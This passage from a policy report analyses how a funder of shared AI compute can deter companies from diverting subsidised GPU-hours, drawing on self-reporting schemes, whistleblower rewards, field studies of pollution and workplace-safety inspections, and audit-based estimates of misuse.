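In the running case, a company that has diverted hours faces a 20% chance of a $2 million penalty, an average loss of $400,000. If it can settle the matter for $399,000, it does slightly better by reporting. A company that is deciding whether to divert hours still expects to lose about $400,000 either way, so the offer hardly affects that decision. (Because the gain is exactly $400,000, the company would end up $1,000 ahead. A penalty of $2.05 million and a charge of $405,000 would remove this small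 profit and still make reporting worthwhile.)

Suppose 20 companies in 100 divert hours despite the penalty because they have urgent contracts that make misuse worth more than $400,000 to them. With 25 audits a year, the monitor catches four of them on average and collects $8 million. If it offers the lower charge, all 20 report and it collects almost the same amount. It then needs to audit only a quarter of the other 80 companies, which saves five audits, or $100,000. It also learns about all 20 cases and can stop those that are still going on. Kaplow and Shavell point out that risk-averse offenders benefit too, because they prefer a certain charge to a gamble.

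The monitor has to keep auditing companies that do not report, even if those audits find nothing, because otherwise offenders would have no reason to come forward.

### How self-reporting fails

The charge for reporting, R, has to satisfy

G ≤ R < pF.

If the charge for confessing is less than the gain from misuse, companies profit by misusing compute and then confessing. If it is more than the expected penalty (the chance of being caught times the penalty), they stay silent. A charge can both deter misuse and encourage confession only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain, so self-reporting cannot make up for weak detection. For example, a company might gain $400,000 by misusing compute through a related company that the monitor has only a 5% chance of catching. If the penalty is $2 million, the expected penalty is $100,000, and the company will not pay $399,000 to confess. Lowering the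 charge to $99,000 would bring in reports, but the company would keep $301,000 of its gain.

A generous discount does more damage when detection is good. With p at 0.2 and a charge of $100,000, the company could divert hours, report itself and keep $300,000 every year. Without the discount, its average gain from misuse would be zero.

The low charge for reporting should expire before the monitor announces its audits. If a company could still report for $399,000 after learning that it had been selected for an audit, it could divert hours every year and confess only when selected, which happens one year in four. Its average cost would fall to about $100,000 a year. A company that has been selected faces an 80% chance of a $2 million penalty, so the monitor can charge it almost $1.6 million for confessing and still leave it better off on average than if it stayed silent.

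A company might also confess to 50,000 diverted hours to draw attention away from another 150,000. The discount should therefore apply only to a full report, and anything left out should carry the ordinary penalty. The $2-an-hour charge suggested earlier for visible mistakes would be enough for honest overruns that the company reports promptly.

Two export control settlements in 2026 suggest how much a company may reduce its penalty by reporting its own violations. BIS fined Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, about $252 million, the legal maximum of twice the value of its illegal shipments. Bosch, a German engineering company, shipped about $72 million of sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei and its affiliates without the required licences. It disclosed the violations voluntarily, cooperated, and agreed to a penalty of about $36 million, half the value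 of its shipments.

If the same maximum applied to Bosch, it paid a quarter of that maximum. On Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, that discount would preserve deterrence if Bosch otherwise had about a 25% chance of being caught and paying the maximum. Nobody outside the company knows whether its chance was about that. The cases also differ in the goods involved. BIS's announcement about Applied Materials doesn't mention any self-disclosure, but it doesn't give that as a reason for the larger fine.

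BIS has also asked data centres and suppliers that broke the older restriction on remote access to disclose their violations. For a company that relied on BIS's earlier advice, disclosure could mean admitting to a violation it thinks never happened. BIS could make the decision easier by publishing the charge for such cases in advance.

### What insiders can see

In the running case, staff have the evidence that the monitor lacks. Telemetry can show that a chip is training a model, but an engineer knows that the model is for a paying client. Staff may also have seen the message asking them to label the job as medical research.

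Suppose five engineers know about the diverted hours and each has a 5% chance of reporting them in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. Combined with independent audits, this would raise p from 20% to 38% and lower the penalty needed to deter the company from $2 million to about $1.05 million. But colleagues share loyalties and fears, and if all five would make the same choice, the chance of a report is still only 5%. In that case p is 24% and the penalty needed is about $1.7 million.

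The company can respond by telling fewer people or by giving each engineer a piece of work that looks harmless. Either step makes the commercial work slower and more expensive, so the possibility of a report can reduce the gain from misuse even if nobody reports anything.

### Rewards and protection

An employee who reports an employer takes a personal risk for a benefit that goes mostly to others. Suppose an engineer earning $200,000 a year expects a 30% chance of being dismissed and spending a year out of work. Reporting then costs the engineer an average of $60,000 in lost salary, and legal protection that cut the risk to 10% would reduce that to $20,000. Some people would accept that loss as a matter of conscience, but protection alone never makes reporting profitable. Legal protection also cannot force other companies in a small industry to hire someone known as an informer.

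A reward can cover the remaining cost. If the engineer would receive 10% of a $2 million penalty, and the report had an even chance of leading to one, the reward would be worth $100,000 on average. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. The US False Claims Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf over fraud involving federal money, and generally gives them 15% to 30% of the proceeds. That law could be a model for subsidised compute, where a company that lies about its work takes public money.

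Rewards can also encourage people to delay reporting. If the penalty is $10 per diverted hour and the reward is 10% of the penalty, an engineer who reports after 50,000 hours earns $50,000, while one who waits until 200,000 earns $200,000. The monitor could cap the reward, or reduce it for people who knew about the misuse for months before reporting it. It should also refuse to reward the person who planned the misuse, or a manager could divert the hours, collect the bonus and then claim the reward for reporting them.

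More reports also mean more false ones. An engineer may report a project change without knowing that the funder approved it, and a dismissed employee may make a false report in revenge. Suppose that six companies in 100 misuse compute, that insiders report 20% of these cases, and that 1% of honest companies face a false report. About 56% of reports would then be accurate. If rewards doubled the reporting of real misuse to 40% but also raised the share of honest companies falsely reported to 5%, only about a third of reports would be accurate.

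By the thresholds calculated earlier for alarms, either share is high enough to justify asking the company for its records (6%) but too low to justify suspending it (83%). A report is most useful when it gives the auditor something specific to check, such as a client or a set of jobs. The monitor can then base any penalty on the records, which also reduces the need to reveal who made the report. Punishing every mistaken report would silence honest witnesses, so only people who knew their report was false should be penalised.

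### The EU AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online tool for whistleblowers in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model's developer can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act. They can stay anonymous and still answer the office's questions through a secure inbox. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the Act, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe their reports were true, but it offers them no reward.

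The tool could help enforce limits on scale, because an employee might know that a company had underreported the size of a training run to stay below 10^25 operations. The directive also covers people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, so it could protect an engineer at the cloud provider.

It would help little in the running example, because the AI Act does not cover the diverted hours. If the EU funded the computing and the company lied to obtain it, an employee might instead report fraud to the European Anti-Fraud Office, which accepts anonymous tips. The whistleblower directive also covers fraud against the EU budget. An engineer is unlikely to know which body to approach, so a funder should name a reporting channel in its terms of access and require each company to show it to everyone who runs jobs on the allocation.

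## How firms have responded to inspections and fines

No published field study appears to have varied audits or penalties on a shared computing cluster and measured how users responded. The closest work concerns prices and technical controls. *Core Hours and Carbon Credits* (2025) describes a game in which players act as scientists with a deadline and a limited computing allocation, and assign jobs to four machines. The researchers randomly gave each player one of three versions to test whether changing how jobs are charged affects people's choices. They did not vary the chance of being caught breaking a rule or the penalty for it.

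Two other studies concern login nodes, the machines through which users enter a cluster and on which they are not supposed to run heavy work. *Unveiling User Behavior on Summit Login Nodes as a User* (2022) is a purely observational study of use and misuse on a US supercomputer. *Arbiter* (Gardner, Migacz and Haymore, 2019) presents software that slows down users who overload a login node and notifies them and the staff. The software reduces load more than fixed quotas do, but slowing users down lowers the load whether or not it deters anyone, so this result is weak evidence of deterrence.

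The evidence therefore has to come from other regulated fields, mainly pollution and workplace safety.

### More inspections

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace-safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly picked some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones (Levine 2012, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*). After an inspection, firms had 9.4% fewer injuries a year and 26% lower injury costs, and the improvement lasted at least five years. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs, wages or sales.

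Cal/OSHA chose the inspected firms at random, but the researchers did not have the list it drew from, so they had to choose the comparison firms themselves. Some of the comparison firms may have been selected for inspection but never visited. The US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its evidence "moderate" for this reason, though injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections.

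The same three researchers conducted a larger study of federal inspections. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a lottery to decide which workplaces with high injury rates to inspect, so the researchers could compare those selected with those not selected, in a sample of 13,251. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, puts the reduction in serious injuries at 4% for each workplace actually inspected, or 0.8 injuries over four years. If inspections had no effect, a difference this large would still turn up by chance about 7% of the time.

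*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) later reported a larger effect for the same programme, with inspections reducing injuries by 9%, or 2.4 injuries over five years. The estimates probably differ partly because OSHA went on to inspect 24% of the workplaces that had lost the lottery. The lower estimate does not correct for this, so it understates the effect of inspections. However, the researchers had committed in advance to the method behind the lower estimate, so they could not have picked it for its result.

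Extra inspections had less effect in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of industrial plants. Compliance rose only slightly.

### Why the results differ

The Californian study compared firms that had an inspection with firms that had gone at least two years without one. In Gujarat, the regulator was already inspecting many of the plants, and the experiment added more visits. A firm may learn little from a second visit that it didn't learn from the first.

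Duflo and colleagues give most weight to how the regulator chose which plants to inspect. It had used its own judgement to send inspectors to the plants it expected to be dirtiest, so the extra random visits found fewer extreme violators. This mattered because the regulator kept its toughest penalties for extreme cases. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports, from the regulator's records, that when a plant exceeded a pollution limit by less than half, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities less than 10% of the time. When pollution was more than ten times the limit, it did so more than 70% of the time.

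The same thing could happen on shared compute. Suppose the funder in the running case imposes its $2 million penalty for one in ten detected diversions of 200,000 GPU-hours and sends a letter about the others. With an audit rate of 25%, the company's expected penalty is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.1 × $2 million = $40,000. Doubling the audit rate raises it to $80,000, still only a fifth of the company's gain.

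Another possible explanation is that employers save money when fewer workers get hurt, so an inspector who points out a hazard may be helping the firm. A factory that cleans its waste water, by contrast, pays for something that mostly benefits other people. Deliberate misuse of compute is more like pollution, because the company loses money by stopping. But a company that overruns its allocation by mistake might be glad to hear from an auditor that a faulty script was wasting compute, just as an employer might be glad to learn of a hazard.

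None of the workplace-safety figures measures how much the possibility of an inspection deters firms. The uninspected firms also knew that an inspector might come, so the comparison shows only how a visit changes the inspected firm. Levine acknowledges this limitation. In Becker's model, the audit rate deters misuse before any audit takes place, and the threat of inspection could have a large effect or none even if each visit has a modest one.

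### What targeting adds

The Gujarat regulator inspected half of the plants less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted.

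Johnson and colleagues estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most injuries. It could have done nearly as well by inspecting those with the most expected injuries. If the same holds for shared compute, a monitor can rank organisations by expected misuse without predicting how each would react to an audit. These estimates come from models, not from field tests of the improved targeting.

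Each also relied on random inspections to show what would have happened under a different policy, which is another reason to keep some audits random. A monitor of shared compute would start with weaker clues than a pollution regulator, which can take samples from a plant's chimney or waste pipe.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Gujarat, highly polluting plants also had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants, moving about half of them to a different auditing system.

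| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average | A central fund paid 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very little oversight | Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

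Under the usual system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. When engineers repeated the measurements, they found that 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance. Plants paid auditors less than it would have cost to take and test the required samples, which suggests that some auditors did not take them. The rules already barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed false reports.

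Under the reformed system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come from selecting more honest firms. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), almost entirely because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, polluted less. Most of these plants were so far above the legal limit that a large reduction still left them in breach. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

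The experiment cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together. Reported pollution jumped when they later added the bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, though something else could have changed at the same time.

The running case shows what a compromised auditor could cost. In a later survey, 43% of readings at plants in the usual system exceeded the limit. If the rate was similar at the time of the audits, auditors were hiding about two-thirds of violations, and the reform cut that to about a seventh. Suppose auditors of shared compute behaved the same way:

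- An auditor whom the company chose would report only a third of the misuse it found. Audit accuracy would fall from 80% to about 27%, the annual detection probability would fall from 20% to about 7%, and the penalty needed to deter the company would rise from $2 million to $6 million.
- With an auditor under the reformed system, the penalty needed would be about $2.3 million.

Making auditors independent would cost little by comparison. In the running example, repeating a fifth of the audits would raise their annual cost from $500,000 to $600,000. If the funder charged all 100 companies equally and put the money into a central fund, each would pay $6,000 a year, or 0.3% of a $2 million subsidy.

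Repeat checks might work better on compute than on pollution. Half of the engineers' visits in Gujarat took place more than ten days after the audit, and a plant's emissions could have changed by then. Locked job records let a second auditor examine exactly what the first one saw.

Randomly assigning auditors every year could be wasteful, though, because an auditor might need weeks to understand an AI company's code and clients. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for work like financial auditing, where learning a client's books is expensive. They also warn that the people who check the auditors might eventually collude with them, a problem a two-year experiment could miss.

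About 30% of the plants in each group submitted no audit report in a typical year, and the dirtiest plants in the usual system seemed especially likely not to submit one. A funder would have to suspend access, or impose another serious penalty, when a company failed to cooperate with its assigned auditor.

### How a fine affects other firms

The inspection studies above mostly measure how the inspected firm reacts. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied how fining one firm affects others. Their sample was 217 large American pulp and paper mills, which had to report their discharges into rivers every month. After a regulator fined one mill, the statewide violation rate fell about 64% in the following year and was still down about 27% the year after. Other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill.

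Only a little over 2% of mills were in violation in an average month, so a 64% reduction would leave about 0.7% in violation. Regulators also did not fine mills at random, and a fine often follows a bad period that might have ended anyway. Shimshack and Ward adjusted for lasting differences between mills and for trends over time, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

The mills reported their own pollution, so they could have responded to fines by lying more. If so, their reports should have looked different when an inspector was present to check them. Shimshack and Ward found no significant difference, even after a recent fine. But they could not rule out that mills temporarily cleaned up for inspectors, who had to discuss their plans with mill managers in advance.

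Whether a regulator had issued a fine mattered much more than the fine's size. Increasing a fine by 1% reduced violations by only 0.11%, so doubling it would reduce them by roughly 7%. Shimshack and Ward detected no effect from formal warnings and orders that did not involve money. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental enforcement, notes that earlier field studies had estimated the effects of the likelihood and severity of punishment separately, without formally comparing them. The evidence from the mills on this comparison is therefore suggestive but not decisive.

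A fine seems to have worked by showing other mills that the regulator was willing to punish violations. The regulator already knew about most violations from the mills' monthly reports but penalised few of them. A fine for misusing shared compute could have the same effect if companies doubted that the funder would punish them. In the earlier example, companies expected to lose only $40,000 on average because the funder punished one finding in ten. If a well-publicised penalty convinced them that the funder would punish every finding, the expected loss would rise to $400,000. But penalising one company does not make audits better at finding misuse elsewhere, so it should deter a company that trusts its cover story less than a fine deters a mill that has already reported its own violation.

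### Publicity

In 2009, OSHA began issuing press releases about serious breaches of safety rules. Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* explains that the policy applied to fines of at least $40,000 and that OSHA sent the releases to local media and trade publications. This created a natural experiment, because a workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA publicised only the first.

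Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cut-off to measure how press releases affected other workplaces. After a press release, those workplaces complied better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much. The trade magazine JLC reports that the improvement was 73% and that nearby workplaces improved more than if OSHA had inspected each of them.

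Johnson's evidence suggests that employers wanted to avoid trouble with their workers, who might demand higher pay or leave if they learnt that a workplace was dangerous. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, weaker trade unions and the decline of local news could reduce the effect.

Workers at an AI company have less reason to punish it for diverting subsidised chips, since the diversion doesn't put them in danger and some may have earned bonuses from the extra work. They might react more strongly if the company had secretly trained a dangerous model. Publicity about a diversion would have to work mainly through other funders and customers, or by showing other users that the funder enforces its rules.

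A funder could show that the rules are enforced without naming the company, by sending every user of a cluster a short account of the breach, the evidence that exposed it and the penalty. Leaving out the name would limit the harm to a company that later won an appeal. It would also avoid the uneven effect of a press release, which can do more damage to a startup looking for investors than to a large company.

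### Escalating penalties

The US Environmental Protection Agency imposes larger fines on repeat violators of air pollution rules, and may label them "high priority violators" and watch them more closely. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated a model of when plants invest in cleaner equipment under this system. In their simulations, removing the escalation while holding fines constant increased the damage from pollution by 164%.

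That is the best field evidence for the idea behind Harrington's model, that a regulator gains leverage by treating firms according to their record. It is still a simulation, so it depends on whether the model describes plants' decisions correctly. The comparison with compute is also weak in one respect, because a factory that has installed a filter will probably keep polluting less for years. A company that stops diverting GPU-hours has made no such investment and can start again as soon as the monitor returns it to ordinary treatment. A monitor may therefore need to keep repeat offenders under closer scrutiny for longer.

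### Gaps in the monitoring schedule

Firms and local governments exploit predictable gaps in monitoring, at least to some extent. Many American air-quality monitors took readings only once every six days, on dates published in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compared those days with the others using satellite data, which did not depend on the schedule. Pollution was about 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The difference was larger when an area was in danger of breaking federal limits, which is when a clean reading is most valuable. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, so local governments probably helped coordinate the response to the schedule.

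An average gap of 1.6% is small, but many polluters have little control over when they pollute. Drivers still have to get to work, and stopping a factory for a day may be expensive. Computing jobs are easier to reschedule. A company that knew the monitor would collect telemetry only in the first week of each month could schedule all its diverted work for the rest of the month.

Someone monitoring a cluster can close part of this gap by auditing past jobs, whereas a regulator cannot go back and measure yesterday's air pollution at a monitor that was switched off. But audits cannot recover evidence that must be collected live, such as detailed power readings or network traffic.

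### Null results and the wider literature

These studies are among the clearest available, and choosing clear results can make enforcement look more reliable than it is. In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson, Rorie and Alper (2016) combined the results of many studies of corporate crime and found limited support for single measures such as new laws or punishment. They concluded that regular inspections with some cooperation or education could have a substantial effect, and that a mixture of measures would probably work best.

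Studies of workplace safety inspections have had mixed results. Levine lists five earlier studies in which some or all kinds of OSHA inspection predicted fewer injuries, and three older ones that found no relationship. None of the eight used random assignment, and two common biases could have pushed their results in opposite directions. Inspectors often visit after a serious accident, when injuries would probably have fallen anyway, which makes inspections look more effective. But inspectors also make firms keep better records, which can make injuries appear to rise. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping.

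Levine and his colleagues avoided that second bias by using insurance claims, because inspections gave firms no new reason to change how they reported them. The same bias would affect a study of shared compute that counted breaches in users' logs. If a new audit programme forced companies to label their jobs accurately, recorded misuse could rise while actual misuse fell.

### Whether AI companies would respond in the same way

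In the field studies, researchers could measure pollution without relying on firms' reports. Duflo and colleagues could send an engineer to sample a factory's waste water, and Zou could use satellites. Nobody outside a company can check what a GPU-hour was used for in the same way. This makes misuse harder to detect and deterrence harder to study, because researchers need to know how much misuse goes undetected. The comparison with pollution is closer for limits on scale, where telemetry and power readings give some independent evidence.

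The firms in two of the studies were also much smaller than the largest AI developers, though a startup with a subsidised allocation might resemble them. Firms in the California study had 34 employees on average, and the factories in the Gujarat auditor experiment had reported capital investment of less than about $2 million. A $40,000 fine, enough to trigger an OSHA press release, would be trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars on chips. Such a company might still fear losing access to a cluster or facing a government investigation, but the studies did not test those penalties on firms that large.

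A fine on one company can deter others even when a regulator oversees only a few. The 217 paper mills were spread across 23 regulatory jurisdictions, about nine in each, and still appeared to react to one another's fines. AI companies often share investors, suppliers and former employees, so news of a penalty would probably travel quickly. But with only a handful of companies, a monitor might go years without a case to publicise, and the effect of fines on the mills had already shrunk by more than half in the second year.

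AI companies can move their work more easily than paper companies can. Shimshack and Ward cite research by Wayne Gray and Ronald Shadbegian, who found that paper companies placed less of their production in states with stricter rules. Moving a paper mill takes years, while a customer with no subsidy to lose may be able to move a training run to another provider in days. If one provider increased its audits and found less misuse, some of the misuse might have moved to other providers.

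The evidence from the mills is hardest to apply to AI compute because a single breach can be worth much more. The mills made the same decision every month, with a modest amount at stake each time, and could learn from a neighbour's fine before deciding again. A company considering a forbidden training run may need to break the rule only once. In the earlier example, deterring a company from pursuing a dangerous capability worth $5 million to it required a $24 million penalty, and studies of ordinary fines can't show how companies would react to stakes that large.

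Even a strong average effect might not be enough when the misuse is dangerous. If a visible penalty reduced misuse by 64%, as it did among the mills, a funder with 20 diversions a year would be left with about seven and could reasonably be pleased. But a regulator expecting five dangerous training runs over a decade would still expect about two.

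## Comparing enforcement designs and checking that they work

The monitor of a shared cluster has to compare enforcement designs by calculation, choose one, and then measure whether misuse falls, because studies of factories and paper mills don't establish the right fine for a cluster.

### Five designs for the same company

Suppose the monitor oversees 100 companies like the one in the running case, each of which could gain $400,000 a year by diverting hours. An audit costs $20,000 and finds misuse 80% of the time. Three of the designs need further assumptions, all of them invented:

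- A one-year ban replaces the fine, and companies value money a year from now at 90% of money today.
- Telemetry costs $100,000 a year. It raises an alarm about half of the companies that misuse compute and 15% of those that comply. The monitor audits the 15 or so companies with alarms and draws ten more at random from the other 85.
- With self-reporting, the fine is $2.05 million and the charge for a company that confesses is $405,000.

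| Design | Detection probability | Expected penalty | Does misuse pay? | Main cost | Key assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits of 25%, $2 million fine | 20% | $400,000 | Breaks even | $500,000 a year for audits | The company can pay and believes the audit rate |
| Same audits, company can lose only $1 million | 20% | $200,000 | Yes, by $200,000 | $500,000, plus misspent subsidy | Nobody else is liable for the rest |
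| Same audits, one-year ban | 20% | $360,000 | Yes, by $40,000 | $500,000, plus approved work that a ban interrupts | The company wants its full allocation next year |
| Alarms direct 15 audits, ten stay random, $2 million fine | 45% | $890,000 | No, it loses $490,000 | $600,000 for audits and telemetry | Diverted work looks different from approved work |
| Random audits with a self-reporting charge | 20% if the company stays silent | $405,000 if it confesses, $410,000 if not | No, it loses $5,000 | Up to $500,000 for audits | The offer closes before the monitor announces its audits |

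A company that misuses compute has a 50% chance of setting off an alarm, which triggers an audit. If it sets off no alarm, it has a 10-in-85 chance of a random audit. Its overall chance of being audited is therefore 56%. An audit finds misuse four times out of five, which gives the 45% chance of detection.

The alarms are the design's weak point. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips, but their classifier cannot identify whose project the training belongs to. If the company's commercial work looks just like its approved work, it sets off alarms no more often than an honest company, and p falls back to 20%. A company that learned to avoid setting off any alarms would face only the ten random audits, and p would be about 9%. The design would then be worse than purely random audits, because the monitor would be using 15 of its 25 audits on honest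 companies.

None of the five designs does much about a company that applies for a second allocation through an affiliate, which the monitor rarely detects.

### Changing the inputs

The next table shows the company's average gain or loss from misusing compute when one input changes and the penalties stay the same. A plus sign means the company gains from misuse.

| Design | Original inputs | Gain of $4 million | Audit accuracy of 40% | No further need for the cluster |
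|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million fine | $0 | +$3.6 million | +$200,000 | $0 |
| Only $1 million to lose | +$200,000 | +$3.8 million | +$300,000 | +$200,000 |
| One-year ban | +$40,000 | +$3.6 million | +$220,000 | +$400,000 |
| Alarm-led audits | −$490,000 | +$3.1 million | −$50,000 | −$490,000 |
| Self-reporting | −$5,000 | +$3.6 million | +$195,000 | −$5,000 |

The design with only $1 million at stake fails even under the original assumptions. The ban narrowly fails under them too, and it deters nothing in a company's last year on the cluster. The $2 million fine and the self-reporting charge work only if every input is right, because neither leaves a margin for error. If accuracy halves, a company that stays silent expects to lose $205,000, so it will not pay $405,000 to report itself. Alarm-led audits still work at the lower accuracy, provided the alarms continue to respond to the diversion.

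None of the five designs would deter a company that stood to gain ten times as much, as it might if it could fulfil a contract only by getting chips at once. Even if the monitor audited every company every year, a $2 million fine would cost an offender only $1.6 million on average. A ban following detection would also end the firm's chances to profit from later violations, an effect that *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) includes in its model of inspections. If the company expected another $4 million from misuse next year, a ban would cost it up to 0.9 × ($2 million + $4 million) = $5.4 million. At p = 0.2, the average cost would still be only about a quarter of this year's gain.

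### The cheapest repair

Sometimes a monitor can strengthen deterrence just by publishing its audit rate. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) points out that, when audits are hidden or the monitor has not committed to them, people respond to the audit rate they expect, which may be lower than the real one. If companies think the monitor audits 15% of them when it audits 25%, they expect to lose $240,000 instead of $400,000. A credible annual report would correct this at almost no cost.

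When a company has little money, the best fix is to combine a small fine with a ban. A company with $1 million can survive a $250,000 fine, and a ban costs it another $1.8 million if it wants to return. With a 0.2 chance of being penalised, its average loss is 0.2 × $2.05 million = $410,000, slightly more than it gains from unauthorised use, and the monitor doesn't need to run extra audits.

That does not work on a company that is leaving. The monitor could double its audits to 50 a year, which would cost another $500,000, or $5,000 per company. It could also demand a deposit. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) shows that the deposit a designer needs rises as audits become rarer, so the designer has to weigh the cost of auditing against the cost of tying up money. In the running case, at an audit rate of 25%, auditing costs only $5,000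 a year per company, while interest on a $2 million deposit costs $200,000. If the monitor audited every company every year, a $500,000 deposit would be enough, and the combined cost per company would fall from $205,000 to $70,000.

How to restore lost accuracy depends on what caused the loss. Suppose auditors started examining three jobs per audit instead of ten, which lowered accuracy to about 41% and the cost of an audit from $20,000 to $13,000. Going back to ten jobs would cost $175,000 a year, while doubling the number of short audits would cost $325,000. Telemetry would cost less, at $100,000, but it helps only if the diverted work stands out.

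*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends making audits more accurate or better targeted rather than adding auditors. In its example, an auditor inspects eight of an organisation's 20 controls and notices a faulty one 80% of the time, so the chance of finding a given fault is 32% in one audit and 69% over three. But perfect accuracy would raise the chance in one audit only to 40%, whereas inspecting all 20 controls would raise it to 80%. The advice is sound when accuracy is cheap to improve, as the book assumes it is with automated checks.

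Raising the fine is free in theory, but the fine needed to deter cheating rises steeply as the chance of detection falls. *ReplayAudit* (2026) calculates the penalty needed when customers pay a contractor to fine-tune an AI model (train it further) and then check a sample of the contractor's records. If the customer checks ten of 200 items, the penalty must exceed 1.45 times the contractor's gain from cheating when ten items are false, and 19 times the gain when only one is. These multiples are one lower than Becker's formula would give, because a contractor who is caught never receives the gain. The calculation assumes that the customer can collect the penalty, and the paper's experiments did not measure deterrence.

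With a $4 million gain, the fine would have to be $20 million under random audits and about $9 million under audits triggered by alarms. A startup could not afford either fine. If the work is lawful and urgent, removing the reason for cheating is cheaper. About $3.6 million of the gain comes from getting chips at once, so a provider that kept some capacity free and sold it immediately at $3 an hour would bring the gain from misuse back to $400,000. The company would need about 280 chips to finish the work within a month. If the work is forbidden, nobody should sell capacity for it, and the monitor has to rely on better detection and penalties beyond fines.

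### Why a fall in recorded violations proves little

Suppose 100 random audits find eight breaches one year and four the next. Misuse may have halved, from 10% of organisations to 5%, with audits catching 80% of breaches in both years. Or misuse may have stayed at 10% while the share of breaches that audits caught fell from 80% to 40%, perhaps because organisations had improved their cover stories.

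Recorded enforcement results can also fall because the monitor does less. According to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in 2024, and its enforcement revenue, most of which comes from unpaid bills rather than audits, fell by 5%. Neither drop is a sign that taxpayers became more honest.

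To find out whether they did, the IRS would need a fresh estimate of the tax people owe but do not pay on time. Barry Johnson explains in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the update due in autumn 2025 is late and that the projection for 2022 still draws on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016. Some earlier projections assumed that compliance rates had not changed, so they cannot be used to detect a change.

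### Estimating the true rate from random audits

Suppose a funder with 2,000 allocations audits 100 of them at random and finds four breaches. If the audits find 80% of misuse and never flag an honest organisation, the estimated true rate is

0.04 ÷ 0.8 = 5%,

or about 100 of the 2,000 allocations.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only four cases. For four findings in 100, the usual "exact" method gives a 95% interval of 1.1% to 9.9%. Four or more findings would turn up only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 1.1%, and four or fewer would be equally rare if it were 9.9%. Dividing both ends by 0.8 gives a range of 1.4% to 12.4%, or between about 28 and 248 allocations. The simpler textbook formula would give 0.2% to 9.8% after the same division, but *%diag_test*, which presents software for evaluating medical tests, warns that this formula is unreliable for small samples and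 for rates near zero.

More audits narrow the range slowly. If 400 audits found 16 breaches, the range would be about 2.9% to 8.0%, but the audits would cost $8 million instead of $2 million. If a second round of 100 audits found two breaches, the range would be 0.3% to 8.8%. That overlaps so much with the range from the first round that the funder could not conclude that misuse had fallen.

False alarms push the estimate down. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review the standard correction, which in this report's terms is

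true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (audit accuracy − false-alarm rate).

If auditors wrongly flag 1% of honest organisations, the estimate falls from 5% to 0.03 ÷ 0.79 = 3.8%. If they wrongly flag 4%, the estimate falls to zero, since mistakes alone could explain all four findings. Edwards and colleagues apply the formula to a survey in which 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the study that measured the test's false-alarm rate, which included only 32 people without HIV.

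### Estimating the rate from targeted audits

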